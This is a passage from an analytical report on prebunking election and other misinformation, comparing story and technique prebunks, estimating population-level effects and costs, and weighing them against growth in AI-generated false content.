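|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, autumn 2022 | Say Biden rightfully won in 2020 | 71.8% | 75.4% | 0.08 |
| Same, Republicans only | Say Biden rightfully won in 2020 | 32.5% | 38.5% | 0.13 |
| Brazil, 2023 | Confident in the 2022 election | 56.6% | 63.4% | 0.14 |
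| Brazil, 2023 | Believe false statements about elections | 29.4% | 23.6% | 0.13 |
| United States, 2023, without the warning | Confident in the 2024 election | 84.5% | 85.5% | 0.03 |
| United States, 2023, without the warning | Believe false statements about elections | 19.5% | 10.6% | 0.25 |
| Same, Republicans only | Believe false statements about elections | 41.3% | 19.7% | 0.48 |

In the American experiments, the prebunks worked best against the specific falsehoods they answered and had much less effect on general trust. Belief in the rumours fell notably among Republicans, the group most inclined to believe them. But these results come from attentive participants who had to spend at least ten seconds on each article and got up to three attempts at a question about it, conditions that a campaign can't impose.

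The team questioned the first American group again in December 2022 and January 2023. One to two months after reading the prebunk, participants still thought fraud in 2020 had been less common than the placebo group did, while the statements by Republican judges and officials had almost no detectable effects left. The later estimates didn't differ measurably from the first ones, but 46 percent of the sample had dropped out by January, so a sizeable decline in the effects could have gone unnoticed. Answering questions straight after reading had also given participants the kind of practice that prolongs the effect of a technique lesson. Other evidence on story prebunks covers shorter periods. The review *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* cites a climate experiment in which protection was still complete after a week.

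The warning did not make the prebunk more effective. Without the warning, the prebunk significantly improved five of six measures of confidence and beliefs about fraud. With it, the prebunk significantly improved none, although the two versions differed significantly on only one measure. Among Republicans, the warning weakened the effect on belief in false statements. This seems to conflict with the chatbot experiments, where a warning alone halved persuasion. The difference may be that the chatbot warning described what the reader was about to see, while the election warning mentioned "politically-motivated groups", which some Republicans may have taken as a reference to their own side.

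"Prebunk" is a slightly misleading name here, since nearly all participants had probably heard claims of fraud before. This is useful for campaigns to know because election rumours come back at every vote, and an explanation of how officials test voting machines stays valid from one election to the next.

### From a rumour to an advertisement

Carey and colleagues adapted their American articles from a web page where the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a federal body, had already matched rumours with facts. A campaign against a new story has to do that work itself, and AI speeds up some parts of it far more than others.

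Language models can quickly spot a rumour that is already circulating, because they can read posts in dozens of languages. Forecasting one is harder, though scheduled events help. Guo and colleagues found that political claims in their data peaked around major elections, and they suggest that their list of strategies could help fact-checkers anticipate stories around such events. A model can also propose a hundred rumours that might appear before a vote, but a campaign can answer only a few, and somebody still has to guess which will catch on.

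The limits are clearest in checking. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate claims about events that took place after its training. It ranked a true claim above a false one 68 times in 100 without help, and about 81 times with the list of strategies. One mistake in five is far too many for a campaign that tells the public a story is false. Newer models that can search the web should do much better once reliable reports exist. But there may be none in the first hours after an event, and then someone has to call the election office. Fabricated references and witnesses make checking take longer.

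Writing prebunks is now the quick part of a campaign. In *Prebunking Elections Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) used a language model to help write prebunks of common election rumours and tested them on 4,293 registered American voters. The prebunks reduced belief in the rumours for at least a week and increased confidence in the election. A team that once needed days to write a text in five languages can now have drafts in minutes, but an expert should still check them because an error in one prebunk would discredit the rest of the campaign.

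AI does little to win trust. In the first American experiment, 43.8 percent of Republicans accepted Biden's victory after reading what Republican judges and officials had said, compared with 38.5 percent after reading the government's explanation. People like those judges are hard to recruit, and the federal agency behind the explanations no longer helps states respond to election misinformation. A public body that openly used a persuasive chatbot instead might meet disapproval. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants who saw the instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign.

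AI also doesn't make people pay attention to prebunks. A prebunk written in ten minutes competes for the same advertising space, at the same price, as one written in a month. A chatbot company could put prebunks into its answers for free, but most conversations offer no natural opening, a problem Velez and colleagues also had. It would do better to answer people who ask about the rumour, which doesn't require a campaign.

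### Coverage, speed and strength

Technique prebunks cover more stories than story prebunks because they apply to posts that scapegoat or frighten, whatever the story. AI narrows this advantage because it can also produce calm false statistics and convincing fake recordings, which technique prebunks do little to counter. Each story prebunk covers only one rumour, but when an event recurs, the same few rumours tend to return and can be answered with the same facts.

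Unlike a story prebunk, a technique video is ready before the story exists. For a scheduled event, this difference hardly matters because the answers can be ready weeks ahead. For an unexpected event, AI can cut writing time to almost nothing, but checking still takes about as long, so a false story still gets a head start of hours or days.

Strength is the hardest to compare, because the two kinds of study measure different things. The 2022 animations had laboratory effects of d = 0.28 to 0.68 on recognising a technique, while the election articles had effects of h = 0.13 to 0.25 on believing falsehoods across whole samples, and 0.48 among American Republicans. Belief is closer to what campaigns are meant to change. *Testing the Efficacy of Attitudinal Inoculation Videos to Enhance COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance* reports a trial that compared the approaches directly, using a video on the rhetoric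 of vaccine misinformation, one on the facts and one that combined them. All three did better than a control video and none was significantly better than the others, though the researchers suspect that the scripts were too alike to tell apart in so short a time.

Neither kind of prebunk helps much against a plain, well-made falsehood about something nobody expected, such as a synthetic recording of an official announcing that a dam has failed. No one can write a rebuttal in advance, and the recording can be convincing without manipulation techniques such as scapegoating or false dichotomies.

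## What the measured rates add up to for a whole population

None of the seven campaigns measured how many fewer people ended up misled. The rough estimate below is based on their published rates and is not a finding by any research team. It starts with everyone a platform shows a video to, then subtracts those who skip it, those who forget it and those who remember it but never think to use it.

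### From the audience to the people helped

If people who skipped the video learned nothing, the average gain across everyone reached was about 0.9 points on American YouTube, where 18 percent watched and the gain among viewers was five points, and 2.6 points on Instagram, where 12 percent watched and the gain was 21 points.

The effect then fades. If a campaign runs every T days and its effect halves every h days, the average share of the effect that survives between campaigns is

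average share kept = (1 − 2^(−T/h)) · h / (T · ln 2)

With a campaign every 90 days, the average effect over time is 55 percent of the initial effect if the half-life is 47 days and 14 percent if it is 8.5 days. Both half-lives come from the same experiment on a climate text, whose effect shrank quickly for the first eight days and slowly after that. Following the measured curve through both stages gives 34 percent. The effect of an advertisement may fade faster because its viewers get no practice, and a half-life of two days would give an average of 3 percent. The formula assumes that each new campaign restores the full effect. In the American booster experiment, showing people the same video again hardly helped, so a real programme would probably need new material every quarter.

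At 34 percent, the YouTube gain falls from 0.9 points to 0.3 and the Instagram gain from 2.6 to 0.9.

The last step is the weakest, because nobody has measured how often people apply the lesson on a real feed without a prompt. The lesson reduced sharing in the simplest mock feed but not in the other three, which is consistent with almost any rate. If we assume, as a placeholder, that people apply it half the time, the effect for YouTube is 0.15 percentage points. At any given moment, about 15 of every 10,000 people reached would notice a manipulation they would otherwise have missed. If a campaign reaches a quarter of a country's population, as Google's nearly did in Poland, that is about 4 of every 10,000 people in the country.

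### The break-even rule

Comparing this with what AI adds requires one more quantity, the fraction f of persuasion that prebunking stops. The simplest assumption is that people who spot a technique are no longer persuaded, and that they were as likely as anyone else to fall for the story. A gain of 0.15 points then means that f is 0.15 percent. Prebunking multiplies the number of people misled by 1 − f, so the total is back where it started once exposure has grown by a factor of

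1 / (1 − f)

Stopping 5 percent of persuasion offsets about 5 percent growth in exposure. Stopping 20 percent offsets 25 percent growth, and stopping 50 percent offsets a doubling.

The table varies the inputs for a country in which everyone gets an advertisement every 90 days.

| Scenario | Gain among people shown the video | Average share kept | Share who use it unprompted | Persuasion stopped (f) | Growth in exposure offset |
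|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, fast forgetting | 0.9 points | 14% | 25% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| YouTube, measured forgetting curve | 0.9 points | 34% | 50% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, slow forgetting | 0.9 points | 55% | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Instagram, slow forgetting | 2.6 points | 55% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Everyone watches the YouTube video | 5 points | 34% | 50% | 0.85% | 0.86% |
| Everyone watches it and nobody forgets | 5 points | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5.3% |
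| The same with the Instagram lift | 21.4 points | 100% | 100% | 21% | 27% |

In the four rows where people can skip the video, f is at most 1.4 percent. No campaign has come close to the conditions in the last two rows.

Prebunking breaks even when f equals the AI-made share of the false content people see, assuming they would not have watched other falsehoods in place of the AI posts. On Science Feedback's figures for October 2025, prebunking would have to stop 24 percent of persuasion on TikTok, 19 percent on YouTube, 7 percent on Facebook, 4.4 percent on X and 2.6 percent on Instagram to break even. These are upper limits, because some of the AI posts may have displaced human ones.

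The assumption about who gets persuaded may understate the benefit of prebunking. Suppose half of all people can already spot the technique and only the other half can be fooled. Every f in the table then doubles, because the gain falls entirely on people who were at risk. The Instagram figure would rise to 2.9 percent, just enough to offset the most that AI could have added there. The assumption also overstates the benefit in another way, because a video on one technique does nothing about a falsehood that doesn't use it. Even appeals to emotion appeared in only about 65 percent of the fact-checked claims that Guo and colleagues labelled.

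The rule does not include the volume of content published. DC Weekly, the Russian-run website, published 2.4 times as much after it adopted a language model. Prebunking would have had to stop 58 percent of the persuasion to compensate if the site's audience had grown by the same factor, but none if nobody read the extra articles. NewsGuard's count of AI news sites, which more than doubled in a year, is of little use to planners for the same reason. By contrast, a change to a recommendation system that showed people 10 percent more false content would far outweigh the benefit in every row with a skippable video. Exposure is also an imperfect guide, because extra posts shown to people who already believe the story add views without misleading many more people.

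Story prebunks do better under the same rule. In the American experiment by Carey and colleagues, the version without a warning lowered belief in false statements about elections from 19.5 to 10.6 percent, an f of 46 percent. In Brazil, f was 20 percent. If only 18 percent of a real audience read as closely as those participants had to, f would be about 8 percent in the United States and 3.5 percent in Brazil, before any forgetting. Those figures are several times what the technique videos achieve, but they apply only to the rumours that the articles answered.

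### Close contests

A small f can still matter in a close election. Suppose a false story reaches ten million voters and changes the votes of 1 percent of them, or 100,000 people. Preventing 0.5 percent of those changes, as in the third row of the table, saves 500 votes. Some elections are decided by fewer votes than that, but these 500 would be scattered across the country.

Producers of disinformation can target selected voters instead of a broad audience. In *You Can't Debunk What You Never See*, Chambers and Robinson (2026) discuss a warning by Scott Goodstein, who worked on Barack Obama's 2008 online campaign, that the most dangerous falsehoods of 2026 will never go viral. They write that an attack that reaches 25,000 carefully chosen voters is worth more than one that reaches ten million of the wrong ones. Reporters and fact-checkers may never see the smaller attack. At the rates used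 above, it would change 250 votes, and a national prebunking campaign would prevent about one of those changes.

A campaign that knew who the 25,000 were could do better. Getting each of them to watch a full video would cost around $1,250 at YouTube's price, and a five-point gain on the day would save about 12 votes. But usually only the attacker knows who they are. The argument from close contests therefore seems much stronger for prebunking where a narrow result is predictable, such as in a marginal district, than for spreading the same money over a country.

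### Whether resistance can spread

The calculation so far counts only the benefit to people who watch the lesson. Vaccines also protect unvaccinated people, because immune people don't pass on the disease. According to CREST, van der Linden says the "ultimate question" is whether enough people can be inoculated to give a population psychological herd immunity, and he thinks this would probably require including inoculation in national school curricula.

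In *Psychological inoculation can reduce susceptibility to misinformation in large rational agent networks*, Pilditch, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) simulated inoculation among 1,000 artificial citizens over 25 rounds. In some runs, a biased broadcaster kept announcing a value of 0.75 when the true value was 0.5. Its messages carried cues of manipulation, and trained citizens were more likely to notice them and reject the message. The training faded after a few rounds, but trained citizens could pass it on to everyone linked to them.

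When 60 percent of citizens got the training at the start, the population's alertness jumped, dipped as the effect wore off, and then climbed again as people passed the training on to others. It settled well above its level without training. Training 20 percent of citizens on each of three occasions produced a similar final level of alertness but protected beliefs less, because many citizens had made up their minds before the later sessions. Citizens rarely rejected true messages.

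Pilditch and colleagues call 60 percent "probably optimistic". It is a long way from what campaigns have managed. If a quarter of a country sees a video and 18 percent of those people watch it, 4.5 percent have had the lesson. Other settings are just as favourable:

- The chance of passing on the training is nominally 5 percent, but it applies in every round. At a steady 5 percent, 72 of every 100 trained citizens would have shared the lesson at least once by round 25.
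- A citizen who gets the lesson from a friend receives its full effect, as if the friend could make them sit through the video.
- The team turned a laboratory effect of d = 0.3 into a rise of 0.3 on an alertness scale from 0 to 1. For a citizen with medium alertness, that is a jump from 0.2 to 0.5.
- Only broadcasters set out to mislead. Citizens share what they honestly think is credible, which leaves out partisans and fake accounts.

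The simulation shows that herd immunity could follow from these assumptions. Of these, the sharing rate most needs checking. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that future research could examine whether people pass an inoculation video on to others in their network.

A second model makes the threshold easier to calculate. Rai, Sharma and Meena (2025), in *IPSR Model*, borrowed the equations that epidemiologists use for a weak vaccine. People are ignorant of the story, prebunked, spreading it, or finished with it, and prebunked people can forget the lesson and become ignorant again. A story takes off if each spreader creates more than one new spreader, and that number is

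R = (b·I + c·P) / s

Here I and P are the shares of the population that are ignorant and prebunked, b and c are the rates at which each group takes up spreading, and s is the rate at which spreaders lose interest. In the team's main example, b is 0.1 and s is 0.04, so R is 2.5 when nobody is prebunked. They set c at 0.01, so prebunking removes nine-tenths of the tendency to spread. Even then, two-thirds of the population would need to be prebunked to push R below 1. With c at 0.05, which they also tried, the story would spread even if everyone had been prebunked, because R would still be 1.25.

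Real lessons are much weaker than that. In the one mock feed where the emotional-language video worked, it cut sharing by a sixth, from roughly 12 posts in 100 to 10. If everyone watched it and nobody forgot it, R would fall from 2.5 to 2.1. Even then, a lesson that strong could stop only stories with an R below 1.2. If 18 percent of people watched, the limit would be about 1.03, so the lesson could stop only stories that were already close to dying out.

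Forgetting further weakens prebunking. Rai and colleagues varied the forgetting rate from 0.011 to 0.08, and at 0.08 the outbreak was much the same as it would have been without prebunking. The equations don't specify a unit of time, but if it is a day, a rate of 0.08 corresponds to a half-life of about nine days, close to the early decay of the climate text. The model uses no real-world data, and everyone in its network has roughly the same number of contacts.

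Real networks have hubs, users with many connections, and reaching them first could make a small campaign more effective. For that reason, *Network Prebunking Problem* (2025) treats the choice of whom to prebunk as an optimisation problem. Applying a solution would require a platform that lets outsiders target individual users, which Roozenbeek and colleagues could not do on Twitter.

### What a national programme would cost

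On YouTube, at five cents a view and a lift of five percentage points, it takes 20 views, or one dollar, to produce one more person who can name the technique the next day. The Instagram campaign was slightly cheaper, at 76 cents for each extra correct answer. Its 889,336 showings at $8.25 per thousand cost about $7,300, or 16 cents for each person who watched half the video. If the true lift was nearer ten points, the margin by which viewers beat guessing, each extra correct answer cost about $1.60. The two Twitter campaigns cost 11 cents per video view.

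The ability that one dollar buys fades, so a programme that runs four campaigns a year and keeps 34 percent of the effect on average pays about $12 a year for each additional person able to spot the technique at any given time. If half of those people use the lesson unprompted, the cost is about $24 a year for each person who does.

If every adult in a country of 50 million adults watched a video once a quarter, the views would cost $10 million a year. On average, 850,000 more people would be able to recognise the technique, and f would be 0.85 percent, as in the fifth row of the table. If false stories would otherwise mislead ten million adults in a year, the programme would prevent 85,000 of those cases at about $120 each. That looks like good value if the falsehood persuades parents to refuse a measles vaccine, but not if it concerns a celebrity. So a campaign can be worth its cost even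 though it does almost nothing to offset the growth in false content.

The actual cost would be higher because it would also include research, production and testing. Moonshot notes that videos with local influencers, which did better in some places, take more time and money than animations. Spending more also can't make people watch. If 18 percent watch each time, an adult needs five or six showings on average to watch once, and someone who skipped the first will probably skip the rest. Reach is also limited, because by Moonshot's count its 2024 campaign had already reached every YouTube user in its target age group.

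Paying for more frequent campaigns has the same problem. If the effect halves in 8.5 days, weekly campaigns would raise the average share of the effect that viewers retain from 14 to 76 percent and cost $130 million a year for those 50 million adults. That assumes each viewing fully renews the effect, and each person would have to watch 52 lessons a year.

### Who pays, and who can refuse

Roozenbeek and colleagues suggested in 2022 that social media companies could give away advertising credits for inoculation videos. Google has been involved in all seven campaigns, the most recent in 2025, and Fortune (2023) reported that the company was planning another in India. If Google cut its funding, most campaigns on this scale could end, and rival platforms have no obvious reason to take over.

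Other organisations' prebunking programmes described in 2026 have different sponsors and are mostly smaller. PERIL's *Prebunking Against Online Hate* (2026) describes a programme by an American research group that tracks hateful stories on mainstream and fringe platforms, catalogues the techniques behind them and turns them into videos, posts, exhibits and games. PERIL says that this builds a "durable critical-thinking skill", a stronger claim than the decay experiments support.

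Fact-checking newsrooms also prebunk. The Reuters Institute's *What fact-checkers in Central and Eastern Europe learnt* (2026) draws on editors in Romania, Bulgaria, Czechia, Moldova and Hungary. They recommend publishing explainers on topics such as postal voting before a rumour appears, working through local influencers and social workers, paying particular attention to older people, and preparing for politicians to call them censors. These methods depend less on bought advertising, though short videos on TikTok or Instagram still reach people only if the platforms show them.

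Universities have focused on speed. Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* (2026) announced a tool that prebunks election rumours in real time, and *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026) reports that AI could help counter such rumours as fast as they spread. In the model, faster writing lets a campaign answer a wider range of stories, but it does not change how many people watch or how soon they forget.

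Platforms also decide which advertisements they will carry. In October 2025, as new European Union rules on political advertising took effect, Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU. Meta's ban covers "social issues" as well as elections. Van der Linden and colleagues ran their British prebunking campaign with Meta's approval for social issue advertising, so Meta might now refuse the same video if it were aimed at young people in France, unless it put the video in another category.

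YouTube is probably more open to technique videos. Moonshot's 2024 animations never mentioned elections, and Google was a sponsor. An advertisement explaining how officials count postal ballots is much more likely to fall under a ban on political advertising, especially if it comes from an independent group in the weeks before a vote. The restrictions would then most affect story prebunks, which have the larger measured effects on belief. Election authorities and broadcasters could still publish these explanations without paying a platform.
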